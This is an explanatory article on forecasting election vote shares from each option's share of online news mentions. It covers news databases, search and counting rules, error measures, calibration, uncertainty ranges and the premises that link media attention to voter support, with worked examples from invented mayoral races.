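# Forecasting election vote shares from each candidate's or option's share of online news attention

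## What a forecast from news attention is

Before an election or referendum, news websites publish thousands of articles that name the candidates, parties or ballot options. Some forecasters count these mentions and use each choice's share of them as a forecast of its share of the vote, without surveying voters. The method depends on journalists mentioning each choice roughly in proportion to the votes it will receive.

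In a mayoral race between Alder, Birch and Cole, a forecaster might search an archive of online news for articles published in the week ending seven days before the vote. The search finds 600 articles that name Alder, 360 that name Birch and 240 that name Cole, with an article that names two candidates counted once for each. Of these 1,200 mentions, Alder has 50 per cent, Birch 30 and Cole 20, and the simplest version of the method uses those shares as the forecast. If Alder then wins 44 per cent of the vote, Birch 34 and Cole 22, the forecast has the order right but is 6 points too high for Alder, 4 too low for Birch and 2 too low for Cole.

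*Forecasting election results by studying brand importance in online news* (Fronzetti Colladon, 2020) did this on a larger scale, with about 35,000 Italian articles from the weeks before four votes. Besides the count described above, its measure, the Semantic Brand Score, includes the words around a name and how the name links other words.

### The terms

An option is anything a voter can choose, whether a candidate, a party, or a referendum answer such as Yes or No. News attention, or media salience, is how much coverage an option gets in a defined set of news sources over a defined period, whatever the tone. A report of a candidate's arrest counts as much as an editorial endorsing the candidate. Coverage is counted in mentions, which some forecasters define as articles that name the option at least once and others as every occurrence of the name.

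An option's mention share is its mentions divided by the mentions of all the options counted, in per cent. Forecasters who worked with social media used the same measure earlier, and *Entity Retrieval and Text Mining for Online Reputation Monitoring* (2018) lists it first among their predictors, as a party's share of all party mentions in a given period. Mention share depends on which options the forecaster counts. If the forecaster leaves Cole out, Alder's mention share rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent with no new articles. An option's vote share is the percentage of valid votes it receives.

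A proxy is something one measures in place of what one wants to know. Here, news coverage is the proxy for support. The lead time is the gap between the last data a forecast uses and the vote, which is seven days in the mayoral example. Forecasters want a long lead time because a forecast on the eve of the vote is of little use, but a longer lead time usually makes the forecast less accurate.

A back-test is a forecast computed after the vote from data that existed before it. An advance forecast is published before the vote. The arithmetic may be the same, but a forecaster running a back-test knows the result while choosing the sources, search words and dates. Evans (2015), in *Evolving approaches to election forecasting*, gives priority to advance forecasts for a related reason: a back-test resembles an explanation of the past more than a prediction. Fronzetti Colladon's four forecasts are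 all back-tests.

### Shares, winners and the size of a miss

A method can forecast vote shares accurately and still name the wrong winner. Evans describes a two-candidate race that ends 49 to 51. Model A forecast 51 to 49, missing each share by 2 points and picking the loser, while Model B forecast 44 to 56, missing by 5 points but picking the winner. Model A is closer as a measurement of how the electorate divided, though most newspaper readers would call Model B the better forecast. In many multi-party elections no party passes 50 per cent, and what counts is each party's share of the vote, which affects the distribution of seats and the coalition talks that follow.

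So forecasters need a way to put a number on the miss across all options at once. Two averages are in common use. With y for an option's vote share, f for its forecast and n for the number of options:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |y − f|

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ (|y − f| / y)

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between forecast and result, in percentage points. In the mayoral race it is (6 + 4 + 2) / 3, or 4 points. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each gap by the result before averaging, so it measures error relative to each option's vote share. Alder's 6-point gap is 13.6 per cent of 44, Birch's 4-point gap is 11.8 per cent of 34, and Cole's 2-point gap is 9.1 per cent of 22, so the MAPE is 11.5 per cent.

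The mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) can differ widely when parties are very unequal in size. Fronzetti Colladon gives the example of one party that wins 1 per cent of the vote and was forecast to win 6, and another that wins 40 and was forecast to win 45. Both forecasts are off by 5 points, so the MAE is 5. The percentage errors are 500 per cent for the small party and 12.5 per cent for the large one, so the MAPE is about 256 per cent. He prefers the MAPE because he considers it worse to give a fringe party six times its real vote than to put a major party at 45 instead of 40.

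That preference is reasonable, but the two measures can rank the same forecasts in opposite order. For the same two parties, one forecaster might put the small party at 6 instead of 1 and the large one correctly at 40, while a rival puts the small party correctly at 1 and the large one at 50. The first forecaster has an MAE of 2.5 points and a MAPE of 250 per cent, and the rival has an MAE of 5 points and a MAPE of 12.5 per cent. Anyone who claims that one method beats another therefore has to say by which measure. The MAPE also treats errors in the two directions unequally, as Fronzetti Colladon acknowledges. A forecast that is too low can never contribute more than 100 per cent, even if it gives the party nothing, whereas a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. A method that regularly underestimates small parties will therefore look better by MAPE than one that regularly overestimates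 them.

The MAE also has a weakness: Evans notes that its value depends on how many candidates the researcher includes. Errors for a party with half a per cent of the vote are small in points, so each fringe party added to the average lowers the MAE without improving the forecast for the main contenders. A close relative of the MAE was among eight measures of polling error that the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a team of reviewers drew up after the 1948 American election, when polls pointed to Thomas Dewey but voters chose Harry Truman.

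### Polls, and the search for substitutes

Vote shares are usually estimated with a vote-intention poll, which asks a sample of people how they mean to vote. *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (Pew Research Center, 2024) describes how these polls work. With probability sampling, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. An opt-in poll instead uses volunteers recruited through advertisements or websites that pay for answers. Some groups answer more readily than others, so the pollster weights the replies: if the sample has too many graduates, each graduate counts for a little less and everyone else for a little more. Because roughly a third of eligible Americans don't vote in presidential elections, the pollster must also guess which respondents will vote, a step that ordinary opinion surveys don't need. The result is the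 percentage of likely voters who support each option. With 1,000 respondents, random sampling alone gives a margin of error of about 3 points either side of that figure, and the real error is often about double. Evans reports that pollsters insist the result describes the state of the race on the day and is not a forecast.

Good polls are expensive. A pollster quoted in Fortune's *2016 election poll nightmare* (2016) said the cost of a first-rate national telephone survey in the United States had risen from $50,000 to at least $70,000 in two years. A decade later, Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (2026) still describes live telephone polls as increasingly expensive and difficult to run. Pollsters have responded by moving online, where most polls now run, according to *How do polls work when no one answers the phone anymore?* (Arias, Atske and colleagues, 2026). Cheap opt-in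 samples have drawn many new firms into polling, so the argument from cost applies only to good polls. Pew Research Center's own comparisons suggest that opt-in surveys can have errors twice as large, on average, as surveys with random samples.

Fewer people also answer polls now. In one long-running series of American telephone polls, the response rate fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 9 per cent in 2016. Online panels have low response rates too. According to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), which covers a national survey of 1,165 adults, 24.9 per cent of the households approached had joined the panel, and 29.7 per cent of the panel members invited to the survey completed it, for an overall response rate of 7.4 per cent. A low response rate biases a poll only if the people who answer lean differently from those who do not, in ways that the weighting fails to correct. People disagree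 about how much harm this now does, and the polling blog FiftyPlusOne has dismissed some of the alarm in the American press in 2026 as hand-wringing.

The most practical reason to use a substitute for polls is that many countries restrict them by law. *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2023* (WAPOR, 2023), a survey of 157 countries by two associations of pollsters and market researchers, found that 46 per cent limit the publication of polls before an election and another 15 per cent do not permit election polling at all. Nearly every country in Latin America has such an embargo, with a median length of seven days. Ecuador bans the publication of new polls in the last ten days before its local vote of 29 November 2026 (Silva, *Ecuador’s Election Poll Ban Starts Tonight*, 2026). Italy's embargo lasts fifteen days. For the constitutional referendum of March 2026, the Italian communications regulator's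 order forbids anyone to publish poll results on the question during that time (AGCOM, *Delibera n. 37/26/CONS*, 2026).

Embargoes of this kind stop the publication of polls just when polls tend to be most accurate, while newspapers keep covering the campaign. Fronzetti Colladon stresses this, and argues that a count of news can fill the gap because a forecaster can repeat it at almost no cost and get results almost in real time. He offers it as a complement to polls, not a replacement. Publishing such a forecast during an embargo may not be allowed, at least in Italy, where the regulator's order extends the ban to other soundings of opinion that could influence voters. A lawyer would need to judge whether that wording covers a table of mention shares.

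### Where the method sits among other forecasts

Since the 1970s, forecasters have also used methods other than polls. Economic models, as Evans describes them, use past elections to estimate how growth, unemployment and the government's popularity affect the vote, then apply those estimates to current figures. They can forecast months ahead, but many predict only the share of the governing party or bloc. In prediction markets, people buy and sell contracts on the result, and forecasters read the prices as the traders' collective estimate. Forecasters also ask members of the public who they think will win, which often works better than one would expect because individual biases tend to cancel out. The Pollyvote project in the United States averages polls, markets, expert judgement and economic models with equal weights, because none has been reliably best.

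Forecasting from news counts is most similar to forecasting from counts of social media posts, which also uses the number of mentions as a stand-in for votes. The review *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) concluded that the volume of posts alone is probably a poor predictor of elections. But news articles differ from posts, because anyone can post about a party a hundred times a day, while an article has normally been through journalists who have some idea of which parties matter.

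### Attention from outlets and attention from audiences

News attention is the coverage that outlets supply, which forecasters sometimes confuse with audience attention, such as searches, page views and clicks. A party can have plenty of one and little of the other, so the accuracy of a forecast based on one is weak evidence of how accurate a forecast based on the other would have been.

In *Wikipedia traffic data and electoral prediction*, Yasseri and Bright (2015) measured both news supply and audience attention for the larger parties in five West European countries at the 2009 and 2014 European Parliament elections. They counted the print newspaper articles that named each party in the week before the vote, and the views of the party's Wikipedia page in the same week. A party's share of page views was almost unrelated to its share of the vote, with a correlation of 0.05. The parties with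 the most traffic were often rising outsiders, such as Podemos in Spain in 2014 or the British National Party in 2009. Yasseri and Bright had expected this pattern, since people look up a party they do not yet know and have little reason to look up one that has governed them for years.

American evidence points the other way. *Wikipedia: A Challenger's Best Friend?* (2020) found that in congressional elections, candidates' Wikipedia page views alone accounted for about half of the variation in vote share, and news coverage alone for about 30 per cent. Adding news coverage to page views barely improved the fit. Differences between ballots may explain some of the disagreement. A congressional race typically has a sitting member and one main challenger, whereas a European ballot includes both governing parties and newcomers, who attract people who are only curious about them.

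The two kinds of attention also affect each other, in directions that are hard to predict. Yasseri and Bright point out that a news story may lead readers to look up a party, or may tell them all they wanted to know, so that they never search. A plain count of articles doesn't account for this, and it gives an article that nobody opened on a small regional site the same weight as a story that a million people read. Fronzetti Colladon suggests weighting articles by the number of visitors to each website, which would add some audience attention to a measure of supply, but his own forecasts weight every site equally.

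## How article counts become a vote-share forecast

The example of Alder, Birch and Cole started with finished article counts. To produce such counts, a forecaster must choose news sources, search words, a counting rule and a range of dates. Some of these choices can change the leading candidate's forecast vote share by more than the margin of error of an ordinary poll.

In a second invented race, Marsh, Novak, Frost and Quinn are standing for mayor. During the chosen week, news sites publish 420 articles that name Marsh, 310 that name Novak, 180 that name Frost and 90 that name Quinn. That makes 1,000 mentions, so the forecast vote shares are 42, 31, 18 and 9 per cent.

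### Choosing the news sources

No database holds all online news, so forecasters work from a partial one. Event Registry, a commercial service, gathers articles through RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of a website's new articles. When Fronzetti Colladon used the service, it followed about 75,000 feeds and took in more than 100,000 articles a day. Of these, 2.74 per cent were in Italian, or roughly 2,700 a day, including sport and weather. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, is free and much larger. It scans news sites around the world and every 15 minutes releases records of the people, organisations and places named in each article, with the article's web address but not its text. Media Cloud, a free archive run for researchers by a non-profit and two American universities, holds more than 1.8 billion articles and grows by almost 400,000 a day, according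 to *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026). Nexis, LexisNexis's licensed archive, goes back decades and is strongest on newspapers.

The size of a database matters less than its mix of sites, because the forecast uses each candidate's share of the articles. If a database misses half of all articles at random, Marsh has about 210 and Novak about 155, and their percentages stay about the same. The forecast changes when the missing sites cover the race differently from the others. Suppose one local site that strongly supports Marsh published 120 of Marsh's 420 articles and only 10 about each rival. A database without that site would hold 300 articles for Marsh, 300 for Novak, 170 for Frost and 80 for Quinn, and Marsh's 11-point lead would become a tie at 35.3 per cent.

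The databases draw on very different sites. Kwak and An (2016), in *Two Tales of the World*, compared GDELT with Event Registry on ten days in 2015 and found that GDELT had between 2.3 and 6.4 times as many articles each day. GDELT drew on 63,268 sites and Event Registry on 20,754, with 13,867 in common. Event Registry lacked 40 per cent of the busiest tenth of GDELT's sites. El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, found even less overlap between GDELT and Common Crawl News, a free archive that a web crawler builds from news sites. Each held about 100 million articles from the first half of 2023, but they shared only 4,626 sites, or 5.4 per cent of the total. That figure may be too low, because several of the busiest Common Crawl addresses in their list begin with "www." and none of the GDELT addresses do. If they compared the addresses as written, they may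 have counted some sites twice. Common Crawl News also contains many pages that are not news, including 92,000 from the shoe company Nike.

More encouragingly, Kwak and An ranked countries by how often each appears in the articles of GDELT and of Event Registry, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two rankings, even though the databases covered very different sites. Relative attention seems to vary less between databases than totals do. But a high correlation is easier to get for the world's countries, which range from the United States to places that hardly ever make the news, than for four mayoral candidates, whose shares of coverage are much closer together.

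Each database also has its own gaps. *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) documents that GDELT's main file of names and places lacks all 1,665 of the 15-minute batches between the evening of 14 June and the early hours of 2 July 2025. Klimin rebuilt part of the missing material from web archives, but it amounts to only about 14 per cent of the expected volume, too little for complete counts. The mix of outlets is also unusual. About 38 per cent of the rebuilt articles would have to come from other sites to match the surrounding weeks, compared with about 13 per cent for two ordinary weeks. Anyone back-testing a vote from that period needs another source.

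Media Cloud's gaps are less sudden. Bermejo and colleagues list paywalls, sites that block their crawler and broken feeds as causes, and they report that the number of articles collected has fallen since 2022. They are unsure why, but suspect that publishers have tightened their defences against AI companies' crawlers or stopped maintaining RSS feeds. *MediaGraph*, a 2026 study of Indian news, also had incomplete data, and some of the article addresses it collected no longer worked. Any collection that starts from feeds can also miss articles because an outlet may put only a fraction of them in its feed, a limitation that *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) acknowledges for three sets of mostly American news.

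Nexis and its competitors have the opposite bias, towards older publishers. Gilbert and Watkins (2020), in *A Comparison of News Databases' Coverage of Digital-Native News*, searched four such databases for 47 outlets that began online. They found 14, and only four had complete coverage over time. A count from Nexis is therefore mainly a count of newspapers, and describing it as online news would be misleading.

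Some of the later steps need the text of the articles, which is harder to get than a count. Media Cloud's users can search the full text but cannot download it because of copyright. Nexis Uni, the university version of Nexis, allowed at most 100 articles per download when *Learning from climate change news* used it in 2020. Event Registry supplies full text for a fee. With GDELT a forecaster can visit each article's address, but many pages have disappeared. In October 2026, *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (Klimin, 2026) tried 577,221 English-language addresses from 2020 to 2025 and obtained usable text for a third of them, from 27 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2025.

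Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli (2026), in *Free Access to World News*, offer a way round this. Since 2020 GDELT has also published the words of each article as fragments, each one word with up to seven words on either side. Their software rebuilds the article by joining fragments whose ends overlap. On 2,211 articles from six American sources, the rebuilt texts had an average similarity of about 0.75 to Event Registry's versions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average rose to about 0.95 for pairs that shared at least 80 per cent of their words and so probably came from the same version of the article. Headlines are sometimes missing. A forecaster who only wants to know whether an article names Marsh can skip the rebuilding and search the fragments for the surname.

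Counting current news costs almost nothing, but calibration needs articles from several past elections, and old articles can be expensive. Klimin records that in October 2026 the news service NewsData.io listed a plan with two years of archives at about $350 a month and one with ten years at $1,300, though academics can ask for a discount of up to 90 per cent. *Infini-News* (2026) now offers free search of 1.3 billion Common Crawl News articles going back to 2016, but the mix of sites is still odd.

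For a single election, a sensible compromise is to search a fixed list of outlets from the country or city concerned in two databases. Media Cloud provides national lists, and GDELT's search tool can restrict results to one country's outlets or to one site. If the two sets of shares differ by several points, the sources are affecting the forecast, and the forecaster can find out why before the vote.

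### Writing the search

A search finds only the spellings the forecaster types in. In a party election, the forecaster must also decide whether to search for the party, its leader or both. Fronzetti Colladon tried all three for the 2018 Italian general election. Leaders' names gave much more accurate forecasts than party names, and adding the party names to the leaders' names did not help. This result doesn't settle the question for other countries, because it comes from one election and he scored the names with the Semantic Brand Score instead of a plain count. He also had good reasons to use two people for the Five Star Movement, Luigi Di Maio and the party's founder Beppe Grillo, and one for each of the other parties, but a second name can bring a party more mentions.

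People's names are also easier for software to extract. Klimin wrote a program that imitates GDELT's and compared the two programs' output on 193,550 English articles. The F1 score, which is 1 when two lists match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.65 for people and 0.42 for organisations, a category that includes parties. Either program could be wrong where they disagree. Still, GDELT's ready-made lists of organisations are among the less reproducible parts of its data, so a forecaster counting mentions of parties would do better to search the text.

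Ambiguous names can badly distort a forecast. In the invented race, a cold spell in the chosen week adds 80 weather reports to the results for "Frost", raising the candidate's count from 180 to 260 articles. Frost's share rises from 18 to 24.1 per cent and Marsh's falls from 42 to 38.9. The usual remedy is to require another word, such as "mayor" or "election", close to the name. GDELT's search tool has an operator that finds words within a set distance of each other. The extra condition also excludes some relevant articles, so the forecaster should apply it to all four candidates, including the three with unambiguous names.

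Sanders and van den Bosch (2022), in *Correlating Political Party Names in Tweets, Newspapers and Election Results*, met this problem in Dutch newspapers. The name of the party DENK is also a form of the Dutch verb for "to think". For tweets, they could have used software to tell the party from the verb, but Nexis gave them only the number of matching articles, not the texts. They left DENK out, partly for this reason and partly because they wanted the same parties in every election. Nexis also ignores the plus sign, so they could not search for "50+", one of the ways newspapers write the name of the pensioners' party 50Plus. For most parties the usual abbreviation was enough, but for GroenLinks they needed the name as one word, the name as two words, and the abbreviation GL. They ran sample searches to check that they were not missing many articles. These searches did not measure how many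 of the articles found for a two-letter term such as GL or SP were about something else, which they would have needed the texts to check.

Referendums are harder because the options are among the most common words in the language. For the 2016 Italian referendum, Fronzetti Colladon first collected articles containing "referendum", "constitutional" or "constitution", then measured Yes and No within them. This excludes most irrelevant articles, but an article about the referendum may still contain "no" in its ordinary sense. Stripping accents from the text, a common cleaning step, would also turn the Italian *sì* (yes) into *si*, a very common pronoun.

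Fronzetti Colladon included party acronyms and politicians' nicknames in his searches, and replaced all the versions of a name with a single term before measuring. He left out words for a party's leanings, such as "socialists", because they were rarer, sometimes brought in unrelated articles and mostly appeared beside a name he was already searching for. Forecasters outside the English-speaking world face a further complication with GDELT, because its search tool works on machine translations into English from 65 languages, according to the GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*. The translation may turn a party's name into ordinary English words, or the surname Grillo into "cricket", its meaning in Italian, so the forecaster has to try both the original and the translated form.

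### Counting

After collecting the articles, the forecaster must decide what counts as a mention. The table shows the shares for the invented race recalculated under six rules, all from the same 1,000 mentions.

| Counting rule | Marsh | Novak | Frost | Quinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each article counts once for each candidate it names | 42.0 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| Every occurrence of a name counts | 46.9 | 34.6 | 13.4 | 5.0 |
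| Copies of an agency story count once | 35.6 | 34.4 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Articles naming all four candidates do not count | 51.6 | 34.4 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Articles naming all four count a quarter for each | 48.3 | 33.2 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Articles on large national sites count three times | 36.7 | 38.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |

The row for occurrences uses assumed averages of three mentions per article naming the candidate for Marsh and Novak, two for Frost and one and a half for Quinn. Counting occurrences gives more weight to candidates who are the subject of an article than to those mentioned in passing. GDELT's search tool allows a compromise, because it can find only the articles in which a word appears at least a given number of times. This works only for single words, so a search can use "Marsh" but not a full name.

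Copies are a bigger problem. News sites republish agency stories, often word for word, and in the table, 100 of Marsh's 420 articles are assumed to be extra copies of one story that names nobody else. Without them, Marsh's lead shrinks from 11 points to just over one. Sanders and van den Bosch counted identical articles in several newspapers as one, though they expected copies to affect all parties about equally. In an earlier study, they had found that leaving out retweets, the nearest equivalent on Twitter, made no substantial difference. Whether to remove copies on different sites depends on what the forecaster wants to measure. If a hundred editors each chose to run the story, the copies are evidence of attention, and each has its own readers. Copies on a single site are a technical accident, and a forecaster should always remove them. *Information Pathways and Voids in Critical German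 Online Communities* found both repeated addresses and repeated headlines within the same site in GDELT's data, and removed them. The forecaster should also compute the shares with and without copies on different sites.

Articles that name every candidate make the candidates' shares more equal. If 90 of the week's articles name all four, they account for all of Quinn's mentions and less than a quarter of Marsh's. Leaving them out would give Quinn a forecast of zero, which is absurd for someone on the ballot. A less drastic method is to divide each article equally among the candidates it names, so that every article has the same total weight. An article naming all four then counts as a quarter of a mention for each.

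The forecaster may also count only the part of an article that people are likely to read. Fronzetti Colladon analysed the first 30 per cent of each text, including the headline, citing research that visitors to an average web page have time to read at most 28 per cent of its words. Analysing the whole text gave no better forecasts, so the main benefit of using only the first part was shorter computing time. Forecasters can do the same with GDELT's fragments, because each is listed with its approximate position in the article.

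Weighting articles by audience can also change the result. In Kwak and An's data, the top tenth of sites published almost 80 per cent of all articles, and among the hundred busiest sites the number of articles had almost no relation to web traffic. A plain count therefore gives the most influence to the sites that publish most, whatever their audience. If large national sites carried 120 of the articles naming Marsh, 190 of those naming Novak, 60 of Frost's and 30 of Quinn's, tripling the weight of those articles puts Novak ahead, as the last row of the table shows. The factor of three is arbitrary, but so is the equal weighting in a plain count. Neither GDELT nor Event Registry offered usable audience figures when Kwak and An compared them, so the forecaster has to find traffic estimates elsewhere. An alternative that needs no traffic estimates is to compute each site's shares separately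 and average them, which stops any one site from dominating.

Most of these rules are rough ways to identify whom an article is about, which a language model can do directly from the text. The two vote studies, by Fronzetti Colladon and by Sanders and van den Bosch, predate the current models and did not use one. The nearest work on news databases is K-N-GDELT, a proposed replacement for GDELT that combines dictionaries with large language models, but Klimin points out that its report includes no measurement of accuracy. Models can produce false details when extracting information from news pages, so a forecaster who uses one should label a few hundred articles by hand and compare them with the model's output. A mistake that affects every candidate equally cancels out in the shares, but if the model wrongly discards a tenth of Marsh's articles and nobody else's, Marsh's share falls from 42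 to 39.5 per cent.

### Choosing the window

The window is the period over which the forecaster counts articles. A short window reflects the current state of the campaign, but a single event can distort it. Suppose Frost insults a nurse on camera and 200 extra articles appear within two days. In a one-week window, Frost's share rises from 18 to 31.7 per cent and Marsh's falls to 35 per cent. If the forecaster counts four weeks, and the other three match the original week, Frost's share rises only to 21.9 per cent. The longer window would dampen a genuine surge in the same way.

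Fronzetti Colladon collected articles for about two months before each vote and computed a separate forecast for each week. He also tried daily forecasts, but they were less accurate and less stable. Sanders and van den Bosch counted articles from the ten days before each election. They wanted a period long enough to smooth out swings in coverage and allow for the lack of Sunday newspapers in the Netherlands, but short enough for most mentions of a party to concern the election. Whole weeks give a more balanced count, because sites publish much less at weekends and a ten-day period includes some days of the week twice.

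The period for counting articles should end before voting day, as in Fronzetti Colladon's data, because articles from that day may contain exit polls or partial results. The forecast's lead time is the time between the end of this period and the vote. GDELT's search tool covered only the previous three months at launch, so a forecaster who plans to use it should save the counts during the campaign.

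### Computing the share and dealing with missing options

In symbols, with m₁ to mₙ for the mentions of the n options, the mention share of option i is

sᵢ = 100 × mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

For Marsh this is 100 × 420 / 1,000, or 42 per cent. Fronzetti Colladon used the same formula with Semantic Brand Scores in place of counts. GDELT's search tool reports the number of matching articles as a percentage of all the articles it monitored in each interval. Those percentages can replace counts in the formula for a single interval, because they all have the same denominator, which cancels. Averaging daily percentages over a week before computing shares would give a day with few monitored articles as much weight as a day with many.

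Leaving out an option inflates all the other shares, as happened to Alder's share when the forecaster dropped Cole. Without Quinn there are 910 mentions, and the other three candidates get 46.2, 34.1 and 19.8 per cent. Their order and the ratios between them stay the same, but each figure is too high as a forecast of that candidate's share of the whole vote. If the three hold 91 per cent of the votes, multiplying each figure by 0.91 restores 42, 31 and 18 per cent.

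A forecaster won't know the 91 per cent until after the election and has to estimate it from polls or earlier results. An estimate of 88 per cent would put Marsh at 40.6, which would be tolerable. Fronzetti Colladon made the adjustment in the other direction, raising the election results to make them comparable with the forecasts. For the first round in Rome in 2016, he left out every candidate below 4.5 per cent. The remaining four had won 91.8 per cent of the vote, so he divided their results by 0.918, and Virginia Raggi's 35.26 per cent became 38.41. This is a fair way to test how well mentions predict the split of the vote among the main candidates, but a forecast made before the election would also have to estimate how much of the vote goes to everyone else.

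The rule for leaving out candidates must also work before the vote. A forecaster can exclude parties that recent polls put below 3 per cent, since no one yet knows which will finish below it. Alternatively, the forecaster can count the minor candidates together as "others", provided the search covers all their names.

### Calibration

So far the forecast assumes that each point of mention share is worth one point of the vote. Calibration replaces that assumption with a relation estimated from earlier elections, usually a straight line:

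forecast vote share = a + b × mention share

The intercept a is the forecast for an option with no mentions, and the slope b is how many percentage points the forecast rises for each extra point of mention share. The one-to-one assumption is a = 0 and b = 1. To estimate a and b, the forecaster collects the mention shares and results of every option in past elections and finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between forecast and result.

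Suppose that earlier mayoral races gave an intercept of 5 and a slope of 0.8. Marsh's 42 per cent of coverage becomes a forecast of 5 + 0.8 × 42 = 38.6 per cent of the vote, Novak's 31 becomes 29.8, Frost's 18 becomes 19.4 and Quinn's 9 becomes 12.2. A slope below 1 moves every candidate's forecast towards the average, which is the right correction if leading candidates get a larger share of coverage than of votes. Real elections have produced slopes both above and below 1, as a later section describes.

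These four forecasts add up to 100 only because the intercept suits a race with four candidates. With n candidates, the calibrated shares add up to n × a + 100 × b, which equals 100 only if the intercept a is 100 × (1 − b) / n. For four candidates and a slope b of 0.8, that gives 5. If the forecaster had estimated the line from races with six candidates, the intercept would have been 3.3, and the forecasts for this race would add up to only 93.3. Forecasters usually correct this by dividing each forecast by the total and multiplying by 100. Estimating the line from races with a similar number of candidates is better, if there are enough of them.

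Calibration works only if the forecaster measures mentions the same way each time. A slope estimated from newspaper counts in Nexis does not apply to online counts in GDELT, and a slope estimated from counts of every occurrence does not apply to counts of articles. A database can also change over time. If large publishers have blocked Media Cloud's crawler since 2022, its mix of outlets has shifted, and a line estimated before then may no longer fit. Using a fixed list of outlets that the forecaster can still reach reduces this problem. Calibration data are also scarce. Six parties in each of five elections provide closer to five independent data points than 30, because all the parties in one election share the same campaign and the same journalists.

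### Attaching a range

A forecast of 42 per cent needs a range so that readers can judge how much to trust it. The formula for a poll's margin of error gives an almost meaningless range here, because it assumes independent draws from the population of interest. Journalists copy each other, and the population of interest is the voters. With 1,000 mentions, Marsh's share has a standard error of √(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000), or 1.6 points, and doubling that gives a margin of about 3 points either side. Collecting 100,000 mentions would shrink the margin to 0.3 points without making Marsh's vote any more predictable.

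The spread across reasonable settings is more informative because it shows how much the forecast depends on the forecaster's choices. In the table above, Marsh's share ranged from 35.6 to 51.6 per cent depending only on the counting rule. But the spread has no probability attached, and it doesn't account for the possibility that attention and votes diverge.

Only past errors can show how often that happens. Suppose that in five earlier races the same method, with the same settings and lead time, was off by −6, +4, +7, −3 and +2 points for the leading candidate. The squared errors add up to 114 and average 22.8, and the square root of that average gives a typical error of 4.8 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent range would normally extend about two typical errors either side of the forecast. Because five races give only a rough estimate of the typical error, the correct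 multiplier is about 2.6, which puts Marsh between 30 and 54 per cent. The range would be too narrow if the forecaster had picked the settings after seeing those five results.

A range of 24 points is nearly useless for predicting the exact share. To predict the winner, the forecaster needs the error in Marsh's lead over Novak, which is often larger than the error in either share because points that one candidate loses tend to go to the other. If Marsh's 42 per cent is 5 points too high and 3 of those points belong to Novak, the lead falls from 11 points to 3. The forecaster therefore needs a separate range for the lead, built from past errors in the lead.

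## The assumptions that let attention stand in for support

A forecaster's past errors show how far attention and votes have diverged, but not why. A simple formula helps to explain it. Suppose that each option has a certain newsworthiness, meaning the number of mentions it gets for each percentage point of its support. Support is the share of the vote the option would win if people voted now. With v for support and w for newsworthiness, the mention share of option i is

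sᵢ = 100 × vᵢwᵢ / (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ)

If all the options are equally newsworthy, the newsworthiness weights w cancel and each option's mention share equals its support. Otherwise at least some mention shares differ from support. Suppose two candidates, Reed and Lowe, have 50 per cent support each, but Reed is a former television presenter and 1.5 times as newsworthy. Multiplying support by newsworthiness gives 75 for Reed and 50 for Lowe, so Reed gets 60 per cent of the mentions and Lowe 40, although they are tied.

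Only the ratio of the candidates' newsworthiness matters. If an exciting campaign doubles the coverage of both, the shares stay at 60 and 40. But small differences in newsworthiness can produce large errors. If Reed and Lowe have equal support, Reed needs to be only 13 per cent more newsworthy to get 53 per cent of the mentions, an error about as large as the sampling margin of an ordinary poll. If Reed had 45 per cent support and Lowe 55, being 25 per cent more newsworthy would still put Reed ahead in mentions. For smaller options the error is smaller in points but larger in proportion. A candidate with 10 per cent support who is 1.5 times as newsworthy as everyone else gets 14.3 per cent of the mentions, an error of about 4 points, or 43 per cent.

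A forecaster who knew how newsworthy each option was could correct the distortion by dividing each mention share by the option's newsworthiness and rescaling to 100. Reed's 60 divided by 1.5 is 40, the same as Lowe's, so both return to 50 per cent. But the forecaster can't infer newsworthiness from the counts alone. A 60–40 split of mentions could come from either a tied race in which Reed is 1.5 times as newsworthy as Lowe or a race in which Reed leads by 20 points and the two are equally newsworthy.

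The forecaster could estimate newsworthiness by comparing mentions with this week's polls, but dividing the mentions by that estimate would only reproduce those polls, so older polls are more useful. Suppose Reed and Lowe were tied in the last polls before an embargo, when Reed had 60 per cent of the mentions, and Reed's share of mentions has since risen to 66 per cent. The corrected forecast gives Reed 56 per cent of the vote, which is right only if Reed has gained supporters since those polls, and not just become more newsworthy.

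### Five premises

Anyone who reads mention shares as vote shares relies on five premises:

- The forecaster's news sources resemble what voters see.
- Coverage follows an option's standing with voters, or creates it.
- Mentions help an option, or at least reflect its strength, even when the coverage is bad.
- Distortions from office, celebrity, scandal and media ownership are small, or the forecaster can correct them.
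- The relation between mentions and votes holds from one election to the next.

Fronzetti Colladon defends the use of online news by arguing that few people have personal contact with politicians, so most voters learn about politics from television and the internet. He also expects much of what appears on television and in newspapers to appear online. But some voters avoid the sites that a news database covers. Echobox, a technology company that forecast the 2017 French presidential election from clicks on news articles, worried that supporters of the far-right Marine Le Pen and the far-left Jean-Luc Mélenchon might be getting their news from social media instead. How much this matters depends on the link between coverage and votes. If journalists give candidates space in proportion to their popularity, even a site with few readers could yield a good forecast, but if coverage wins votes,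 the forecaster has to count the outlets that voters read.

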